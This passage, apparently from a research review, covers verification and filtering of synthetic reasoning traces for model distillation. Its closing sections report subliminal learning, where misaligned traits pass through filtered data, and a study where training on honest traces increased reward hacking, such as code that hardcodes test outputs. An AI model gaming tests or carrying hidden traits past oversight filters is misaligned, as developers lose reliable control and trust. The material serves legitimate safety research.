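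These effects are hard to separate in Pandit and colleagues' results. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's, which looks like self-preference. It was also worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, and all three models found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch. Some of Gemini's apparent leniency towards itself must therefore come from its errors being subtle.

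### When two critics miss the same faults

A critic can also miss an error because it makes the same mistake as the solver, such as treating a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall as cancelling out. Hiding who wrote the solution would not prevent this.

Adding a second critic helps only as far as the two critics miss different faults. Suppose each misses a share *m* of them, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

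$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two critics each miss 20% of faulty traces and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses correlate at 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 100 faulty traces, the first critic misses 20, and the second catches 16 of those if its misses are independent but only 8 if they are correlated.

Adding a second critic also causes more valid traces to be rejected. If each critic wrongly rejects 10% of valid traces and a trace has to pass both, two independent critics reject 19% of them. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they reject 14.5%. When a second critic rejects few additional traces, the two critics may be making the same mistakes, so the small number of extra rejections does not prove that the data are clean.

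Using different model families should lower the correlation, but it won't remove it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after controlling for ability. Mistakes were also becoming more alike as models became more capable. If that trend continues, choosing a critic from another company will offer less protection than it did with earlier models. A developer can estimate the correlation by planting faults in some traces and counting how many both critics miss, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

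### Looking outside the trace

External evidence can correct a mistake that every available model would make. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a critic with 4 billion parameters that can run short Python programs. It reviews each solution in two ways:

1. A forward pass follows the solution from the problem to the answer and checks whether each step follows from the one before.
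2. A backward pass starts from the answer and checks whether the solution meets all of the problem's conditions.

In each pass, the critic plans its checks, then carries them out one at a time, running code up to three times. In one example, a solution miscounted the ways to choose three numbers from a group of 34 as 5,884. An ordinary critic repeated that number and approved the solution. The new critic ran a program, got the correct 5,984 and rejected the solution.

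The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write 128 solutions to each problem and let each critic choose one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right.

| Critic | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the starting model | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| New critic without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| New critic with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

Python therefore accounts for 1.6 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 and 2.3 of the 5.5 on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions. Most of the rest comes from the training and the more structured review. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is measured against a different reward model, so it overstates the improvement over the starting model. The full review used 8,349 tokens per solution, compared with 2,560 for the starting model, and took nearly three times as long.

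In medicine, a critic more often needs a fact than a calculation. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to search a collection of medical texts while judging a trace. The model examines a claim, writes a query, reads the retrieved documents and decides whether to search again. During training, it received a reward when its final verdict matched a label for the whole trace and its output had the right format.

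This critic raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA when used to select among the model's answers. These are relative gains, so a 23.5% rise from 50% accuracy would reach about 62%. They also reflect more than the effect of retrieval, because they compare the Qwen model alone with a full system that sampled up to 32 traces and took a vote weighted by the critic's verdicts. Voting without any critic would probably have produced some of the improvement.

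Retrieved evidence is useful only if it bears on the disputed step. A program can correctly calculate the wrong quantity, and a medical text can support a true statement that doesn't justify the diagnosis. The reward in both experiments also depended on the final verdict, so a critic could earn it by rejecting a bad trace for the wrong reason.

The case for external evidence is clearest when a trace describes actions. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested critics on records of AI agents at work, including cases where an agent's action silently failed to change anything. Each critic's score was the share of faulty cases it flagged minus the share of matching clean cases it flagged. On the silent failures, two critics that could read the trace scored −0.10 and −0.20, so they flagged clean cases more often than faulty ones. A critic that compared the agent's actions with the final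 state of the system scored a perfect 1.00. A written derivation has no such state to check, so this method suits traces of coding or office work better than mathematical arguments.

### Scoring more than once

A cheaper remedy is to ask the same critic again. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts at tasks in Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line. The critic rates each attempt on a scale. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable rating, but Kwok and colleagues averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

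$$s = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $p(v_g)$ is the probability the critic gives to rating $v_g$, $\phi(v_g)$ is the rating's numerical value, and *G* is the number of ratings on the scale. For example, a critic might give one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge, which outputs only the most likely rating, would give both a 5, while the weighted scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

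In one case, two attempts to speed up a database query both produced faster queries, but only the successful attempt included a check of its results against the original database. In 100 comparisons of the two, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale gave them equal scores 88 times. Weighted scores on the same scale ranked the successful attempt higher 69 times, and a 20-point scale raised this to 77. The other 23 comparisons on the 20-point scale favoured the failed attempt, so removing ties doesn't always identify the better attempt.

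Across the test, one weighted score per attempt ranked the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time, and the average of 16 scores did so 77.5% of the time. The gain is modest because averaging removes only random variation. If each score equals the true quality plus a fixed bias *b* and an independent random error with variance σ², then the expected squared error of an average of *K* scores is

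$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

More scores shrink the second term but don't change the first. Splitting the judgment into three questions, about the task's requirements, the output and any signs of failure, and combining them gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each question alone.

Kwok and colleagues then used the full method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect critic would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

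Hard2Verify found even less benefit from repeated judgments. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20B hardly changed accuracy on individual steps. Letting the model think longer in a single review raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. A model that skips a calculation in one quick review will probably skip it in the next, but it may do the calculation if it thinks longer.

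Another way to use the extra computation is to separate finding errors from confirming them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one model breaks a solution into parts and proposes as many possible errors as it can. A second model examines each proposed error separately and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. The design relies on the observation that models that fail to locate an error can often correct it once given its location. The first model can propose errors liberally because the second filters out false alarms, but the second does not look for errors that the first missed.

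## What flawed traces do to the trained model

Checkers and critics let some faulty traces into the training set, and strict ones also discard many good traces. Whether strictness is worth that loss depends on how much faulty traces harm the student. Several research groups have tested this by training one copy of a student on traces with right answers ("right traces") and another on traces with wrong answers ("wrong traces"). The copy trained on wrong traces often but not always does almost as well.

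### Training only on wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. Math-Verify found right answers in 22,222 of the 48,000 traces and wrong answers in the other 25,778. The researchers then trained one copy of each of four student models on the traces with right answers and another copy on those with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

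| Student | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

A second training formula gave similar results. Over both formulas, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. This slightly overstates the value of the wrong traces, because it includes what the students could do before training. The wrong traces produced 94.7% as much improvement as the right ones. Llama had the lowest share in the table, at 79%.

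The pattern also held with other teachers. With traces from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the gap was 0.6 points for one student and 0.1 for another. Qwen3-4B wrote much longer traces in its thinking mode. With those, the larger of two students scored 46.5 after training on right answers and 44.4 after training on wrong ones.

The set of traces with wrong answers is 16% larger than the correct set. It also contains more attempts at hard problems, because problems that the teacher always solves produce no wrong traces. Both differences could hide some of the damage that the errors do to the trained model.

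Wrong traces also helped when right ones were scarce. Trained on 512 right traces, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4%, and adding five wrong traces for each right one raised the average to 26.4%. The larger set had six times as many examples, so the result shows only that adding wrong traces can be better than adding none. The benefit shrank as the number of right traces grew.

### How wrong a wrong trace is

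One problem in Yu and colleagues' data is to compute the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. One trace with a wrong answer correctly rewrites the factors as (*k* + 1)/*k*, but starts at *k* = 2 instead of *k* = 1. It then cancels the terms properly and gets 503/2. A student could still learn the whole method from this trace, apart from the starting point.

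In a long trace, even a low error rate per step produces many wrong answers. Suppose a trace has 30 steps, each step independently has a 2.5% chance of going wrong, and any error spoils the answer. The share of traces with wrong answers is then

$$1 - 0.975^{30} \approx 0.53$$

which is close to the 54% in this experiment. But the average wrong trace would contain only 1.4 errors, so about 95% of its steps would be sound.

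The teacher's errors may also do little damage if they differ from one attempt to the next. Fine-tuning makes a continuation more probable the more often it appears in the data. If the teacher takes the right step 95% of the time and makes different mistakes the rest of the time, the right step remains the student's most probable one. This no longer holds if the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

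Traces that reach the right answer can still contain serious flaws. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined ten right and ten wrong traces from each of two teachers, a Gemma model and a Qwen model. It found fundamental flaws in four of Gemma's right traces and two of Qwen's, but only minor problems in six of Gemma's wrong traces and seven of Qwen's. In one problem, a pupil must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The trace counts the three programmes that contain both mathematics courses, counts the same three twice more, and reaches 9. The correct total is also 9, but it consists of those three programmes and six with only one mathematics course, which the trace never counts. Forty traces are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the final answer is a rough way to sort good reasoning from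 bad.

### Learning a way of working

Yu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Hypothesis, which holds that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs and mainly learns from long traces how to use it, by splitting a problem into parts and sustaining a derivation over many steps. A trace can demonstrate these skills even if it contains a slip.

Their students' starting point fits this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got only 6.9% of its attempts right, but it solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training raised the share solved at least once only to 57.5% with right traces and 56.1% with wrong ones. The student mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which may not require correct examples.

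Yu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in two ways. First, they tested the students on their training problems. Qwen3-4B had trained only on wrong answers to these problems, nearly nine per problem on average, so memorising them should have sharply lowered its accuracy. Instead, its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for the copy trained on right answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because wrong attempts at the same problem often reach different answers, which leaves no single wrong answer to memorise.

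The other experiment used only problems the student could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for an 8-billion-parameter student and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on many traces for these easy problems improved scores on other tests about as much as training on the 3,000 random problems. The students can't have gained much from new answers, though a trace for an easy problem may still contain a technique useful elsewhere.

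In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that how a teacher model reasons can matter more than how accurate it is. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had no such training. The larger teacher scored higher on a set of AMC competition problems, at 42.5% against 27.5%. But a 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH after learning from the smaller teacher, compared with 67.2% after learning from the larger one. The student taught by the smaller teacher also did better on three other tests.

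The form of the traces can matter much more than the correctness of their answers. Guha and colleagues removed self-reflection from 12,000 traces, using marker phrases such as "but wait" to find it. The student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. The edit also cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330, so it must have deleted much of the working too. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing reflection from that of losing the working.

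Yu and colleagues' second training formula offers another clue. The usual formula minimises −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability that the student gives it. The alternative minimises −*p*. Their gradients, the directions in which they push the student's parameters, are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

so under the usual formula, a token with a probability of 1% gets 100 times as much weight as it does under the alternative. On short traces, ignoring such surprises helped. On traces that averaged 9,000 tokens, it was disastrous for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 17.0 with the alternative formula and 46.4 with the usual one. The outputs of the poorer copy were also about twice as long. Yu and colleagues suggest that the surprising tokens in long traces include the points where the writer changes course or stops, which a student has to learn. That fits their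 hypothesis, though the scores alone don't identify the tokens responsible.

Chandra and colleagues instead emphasise how closely a trace resembles what the student would write anyway. They compared human-written solutions with right and wrong traces by Gemma-2-27B. On grade-school problems, with 594 training examples in each case, the student, Gemma-2-2B, scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after right traces and 40% after wrong ones. The model-written text was also easier for the student to predict from the start. On MATH, the student's initial loss per token was 0.86 for human solutions and 0.57 for right traces, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 42% and 57%.

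To test this explanation, they had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. However, paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the student is choosing between) fell from 4.00 to 3.87. Because the larger model is stronger, it may also have made the solutions clearer.

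### Faults that do harm

Traces with bad content make poor training data even if they are written step by step in a familiar style. Chandra and colleagues told Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct traces in different proportions. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on MATH problems after training on each mixture.

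| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17% |
| Right traces | 23% |
| Ordinary wrong traces | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed, 75% right | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed, 50% right | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed, 25% right | 12% |
| Completely flawed only | 8% |

Training on the completely flawed traces lowered the model's score below the 12% it had before training. Yet at the start of training, these traces were almost as easy for the model to predict as the right ones, with a loss of 0.59. Replacing a quarter of the right traces with flawed ones removed nearly half of the 11-point gain that right traces alone had produced, though Chandra and colleagues conclude from this result that models tolerate a moderate amount of error. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best the student reached during training.

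Ordinary wrong traces were also much less useful in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Three student models scored 34 to 38% after training on right traces and 16 to 21% after training on wrong ones. The wrong traces Chandra and colleagues used all obeyed the rules of the game, so broken formatting can't explain the gap. Most steps in a long derivation remain useful after a slip, but a wrong Countdown trace never demonstrates finding the right combination, which is the hard part of the game.

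Yu and colleagues also cite Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who distinguished isolated slips, such as one miscalculation, from errors that corrupt every later step. Models in that study tolerated many isolated slips but were sensitive to even a few of the corrupting errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their wrong traces came from a competent teacher and were often nearly correct, so their result is a poor guide to traces from a teacher given problems beyond its ability.

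### When filtering pays

Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most when the teacher is weak. Each teacher wrote one trace per problem. The researchers trained one copy of the student on all the traces and another only on those with correct answers. The table gives scores on MATH problems.

| Teacher and its own score | Student | Before training | All traces | Right answers only |
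|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, 32.2 | 7 billion | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 59.0 | 7 billion | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 59.0 | 14 billion | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, 77.8 | 14 billion | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, 80.6 | 32 billion | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 |

With the weakest teacher, training on all the traces lowered the student's score by 8.2 points, while training only on those with right answers raised it by 9.0. With the strongest teacher, filtering made almost no difference. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter students each had two teachers, and both gained more from filtering the weaker teacher's traces, so student size alone doesn't explain the pattern. A weak teacher produces more wrong traces, and its wrong traces are probably worse. Filtering helped even though it left fewer examples to train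 on.

Yuan and colleagues' comparison of right traces with wrong traces alone is harder to interpret. Over five tests, students trained on wrong traces scored 7.0, 2.9 and 3.9 points lower than those trained on right ones, from the smallest student to the largest. Much of that gap comes from the AMC test, where each student had one attempt at each of 40 problems. Without it, the gaps are 3.7, 1.8 and 1.1 points. The training sets also differed in size. A teacher that is right 80% of the time produces four right traces for every wrong one, so part of the gap may come from training on less data.

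To control for quantity, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied each filter, and trained a student on 31,600 of the remaining answers. The student trained on a random selection scored 41.6 on average, and the student trained on answers verified by a GPT model scored 40.0. On mathematics tests alone, the student trained on verified answers scored 3.4 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong teacher, so it presumably gave fewer wrong answers to remove, and the verifier may also have rejected useful traces on hard problems.

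Filtering with generated unit tests didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for the Python answers in a pool of programming examples. One student model was trained on 16,000 examples filtered with these tests, and another on 16,000 unfiltered examples. The student trained on filtered data scored lower on all three programming benchmarks, for example 36.0 against 38.5 on LiveCodeBench. Because model-written tests are often defective, this result is stronger evidence against using poorly written tests than against testing code in general.

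Filtering can also remove too many examples. When Guha and colleagues filtered an earlier dataset with Math-Verify, 83,000 examples remained, compared with 114,000 with a model judge. The student's score on MATH-500 fell from 89.0 to 82.2, and its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 fell from 44.0 to 22.7. The lost examples would have included right answers in forms that Math-Verify couldn't match.

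*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim from a smaller experiment. Its method trains a reasoning model on its own traces, many of them shortened, so that the model learns to think less on easy problems. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition. Training on only the 421 with right answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The paper concludes that the reasoning process matters more than the outcome, and points out that the filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so a random sample of 421 traces would have been a fairer comparison with the filtered set. Each test also has only 30 problems, so the differences are two and six problems.

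In an early study of this kind of training, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) found that more traces per problem improved the student. They used a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the teacher and kept every trace that reached the right answer, without checking the steps. With one trace per problem, a 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 33.3% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. With up to 64 traces per problem, it scored 53.3%. When extra traces help this much, a filter improves the student only if the traces it removes are harmful enough to outweigh the loss of data.

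### Removing right answers with faulty steps

Filtering traces by their steps might work better than filtering them only by their answers. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, from an existing dataset, of a trace that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Jerry takes two antacids that weigh 2 grams each and contain 5% zinc, then *x* antacids that weigh 1 gram each and contain 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. The trace counts only one of the larger antacids and gets *x* = 3.67. It then rounds down to the correct answer, 3, on the grounds that nobody takes a fraction of an antacid.

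Their method looks for such traces as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the trace and calculates the entropy at each token, $H_i = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token *v*. Entropy is high where many continuations are plausible.
2. A program cuts the trace into five segments at points of high entropy, spread out along the text.
3. After each of the first four segments, a small model finishes the solution eight times. The share of right answers after segment *k* is $\hat a_k$.
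4. The trace stays in the dataset only if $\hat a_1 \le \hat a_2 \le \hat a_3 \le \hat a_4$, so that no segment makes the right answer less likely.

This removed 13% of the MetaMathQA dataset and 44% of NuminaMath. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Student and dataset | All traces | Filtered with random cuts | Filtered with cuts at high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 25.9 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
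| Llama 3.1 8B, NuminaMath | 32.5 | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.2 | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.9 | 40.7 | 46.1 |

The gains range from 2.3 to 5.2 points, although about half of each MetaMathQA gain comes from a single 40-problem test. There was no random subset of the same size for comparison. But random cuts that removed similar amounts of data brought no consistent gain, so a smaller dataset alone can't explain the improvement.

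It is less clear that the filter works by finding faulty steps, because some of the gain could come from a changed mix of problems. Suppose a trace is valid and the small model's true success rate stays at 50% after every segment. With eight attempts per measurement, there is only an 11% chance that none of the four measured rates is lower than the one before it, so the filter would usually discard the trace. It therefore favours problems that the small model almost always solves.

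### The size of the student

In one of Guha and colleagues' experiments, verifying the training data helped a student with 32 billion parameters but hurt one with 7 billion. The larger student averaged 64.5 when trained on verified data and 62.1 on unverified data, while the smaller one averaged 41.9 and 45.0. It may be that a large model already works methodically and gains more from accuracy, while a small one still needs as many demonstrations as it can get.

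The detailed scores don't fit this explanation well. Science scores changed the most at both sizes, rising 3.2 points for the large student and falling 5.0 for the small one. The pipeline had verified only mathematics, code and puzzles, so removing wrong science answers can't be the cause, although changes in the mathematics data or in the balance of subjects may have affected the science scores. Yuan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student also gained almost nothing on MATH from filtering. In the evidence so far, the teacher's strength predicts the effect of filtering better than the student's size does.

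### What benchmark scores leave out

These experiments mainly measure whether the student's final answers are right. That provides little evidence about its reasoning, because a student could keep its accuracy while writing more invalid steps.

Uesato and colleagues' comparison of training methods and Puduppully and colleagues' experiment with damaged traces both showed that a model's accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether its reasoning is valid. Neither compared correct traces with ordinary wrong ones, but both suggest that models whose accuracy differs by only one or two points could differ more in the validity of their reasoning.

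The closest evidence on factual errors comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment with science questions. A student model with 4 billion parameters scored 36.4 on GPQA Diamond after training on wrong science traces and 34.8 after training on right ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 49.4 and 49.0. The wrong traces evidently didn't erase much knowledge. But these tests would not detect false statements in the model's reasoning if it still chose the right option.

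Flawed traces could also harm calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Every trace in Yu and colleagues' wrong set ends in a false answer, and many are worded as confidently as correct traces. A student trained on them might learn to sound certain regardless of the evidence. Its average accuracy wouldn't reveal this, or the traits that a student picks up from traces with no visible fault.

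A developer could measure the first two effects by having people check the steps and factual claims in a few hundred correct answers from each student. Measuring calibration would only require prompting both students for their confidence in their answers and comparing it with the answer key.

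## Biases that survive filtering, and what repeated rounds do to them

A trace with a right answer and valid steps can still give the student a preference that nobody intended. Answer checkers and critics check the text for faults, but the student learns which tokens the writer tends to produce, and that depends on the writer's earlier training and instructions as well as on the problem.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

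Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper later appeared in *Nature* as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment, which works as follows:

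1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher performs an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of random numbers.
3. A filter removes malformed outputs and any that refer to the trait.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
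5. A control student trains on the same kind of data from a model without the trait.
6. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

In the original experiment, students of the teacher that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma models. In their most striking case, the control version of Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, and the version trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. But the effect was uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a third model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

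A filter can find very little in such data. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from control numbers, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cloud and colleagues also tested reasoning traces from a teacher that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. The teacher solved grade-school mathematics problems step by step. The researchers then used an answer checker to discard traces with wrong answers and a critic model to discard traces it judged misaligned. Students trained on the remaining traces still gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to mathematics.

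*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misalignment passes from teacher to student through different kinds of data. The teachers were Llama models fine-tuned on bad medical or sports answers. The students learned from them on either 1,200 general prompts or 7,500 problems from the MATH competition set. The table shows the share of the students' answers to medical and sports questions that were coherent but misaligned. The rate was 83.3% for the teachers and 6.7% for the model before training.

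| How the student learned | General prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own text, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In the first two rows, a Gemini model removed misaligned answers to the general prompts before the student trained on the remaining answers. Training on mathematics transferred much less of the trait, even with six times as many examples, but still raised the rate well above 6.7%.

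The last row matters for critics because the teacher wrote nothing and only assigned probabilities to the student's own words. In another test, the teacher supplied token probabilities for the correct solutions that come with the MATH dataset, and the students' rate still reached 21.8%. So a model that grades every token can pass on a trait even when it didn't write the text.

### Why a shared base model matters

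Cloud and colleagues proved that the content of the data need not matter when teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let the teacher's trait correspond to a small change $\delta$ in those parameters. For any input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J_x\delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

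$$\Delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap is never negative for any $x$, so a small step can't take the student away from the teacher. If the student has a different base model, its matrix also differs, and the argument fails. The theorem covers one small step of imitation, while real training takes thousands of steps on sampled tokens, so the theorem doesn't determine how strong the effect will be.

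*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Training a student on the teacher's numbers installs a closely aligned vector in the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Adding a vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never changed the original model's stated preference, and students did not pick up those preferences either. The vectors also helped a model predict its own numbers much better than another model's, which would explain why transfer between different models usually fails.

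The effect is also sensitive to the training method and the system prompt. Most of the open-model experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training. In Nief, Fu and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

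On present evidence, a developer who trains all of a student's parameters therefore has less reason to worry about hidden preferences. Some doubt remains because the original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

Choosing a teacher from another model family should also help, but not always. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. It also describes a method that transmits a trait by keeping only the existing preference data that a prompted teacher agrees with. A critic that only selects among other models' traces could presumably transmit a trait in the same way by accident.

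Many pipelines can't use this protection because their roles share a base model by design. In STaR, the model trains on its own output, and in Reasoning with Grounded Critique, the target model writes every step of its own training traces.

### A thinker's wording

A thinker often receives a sound trace and only rewrites it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences to test whether rewriting leaves room for a model's preferences. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. They kept only paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed any that contained words connected with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases.

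Compared with a student of a neutral paraphraser, this student named dolphins 19.1 points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effect was two to three points for elephants and wolves, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero for owls. When the model biased toward dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them, its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often.

The preference transferred regardless of what the text meant, even when the text explicitly contradicted it, so a critic that checks whether a thinker has preserved a trace's meaning does not protect against this kind of bias. The experiment used one model as both writer and student, and a preference for dolphins is very different from a harmful trait. Still, the result suggests that in a pipeline with a thinker, the thinker's relationship to the student matters as well as the solver's.

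### A reward hacker from perfect labels

Instructions that a developer deletes before training can leave more readable traces. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check, for example by writing code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the task. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) trained models on programming solutions that contained no such hacks, and some of the models hacked more afterwards.

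The researchers used programming tasks in which a test could be wrong. GPT-4o-mini wrote traces and solutions under a system prompt that encouraged hacking. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest ones. A judge model did most of this filtering, and they removed two or three hacks it had missed by hand. They then deleted the system prompt and trained models on the 146 remaining solutions.

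Hacking increased in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, the final rate was higher than after training on the same data with the hack-encouraging prompt left in.

The content of the traces may explain the effect. Azarbal and colleagues found that half of them mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Every trace ended in honest code, but many included unprompted reasoning about the tests. A student that learns to reason about the tests on every problem may sometimes act on that reasoning. The effect appeared in several base models, so hidden signals between matching models can't be the whole cause.

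The original post also emphasized that this training produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. A commenter objected that the models trained on hacks kept the hack-encouraging prompt during training, so they may have learned to hack only when told to, which weakens the comparison. The researchers also ran no version with the reasoning removed or rewritten. Azarbal agreed that both would be valuable. If the effect vanished without the reasoning, the explanation would be much better supported.

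Hints, answers and a critic's guidance could affect a student in the same way even after a developer deletes them. This transfer can also be useful. In later work, Azarbal generated answers with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers with prompts that tolerated it, a method she calls recontextualization.

### Safety policies, where a judge replaces the answer key

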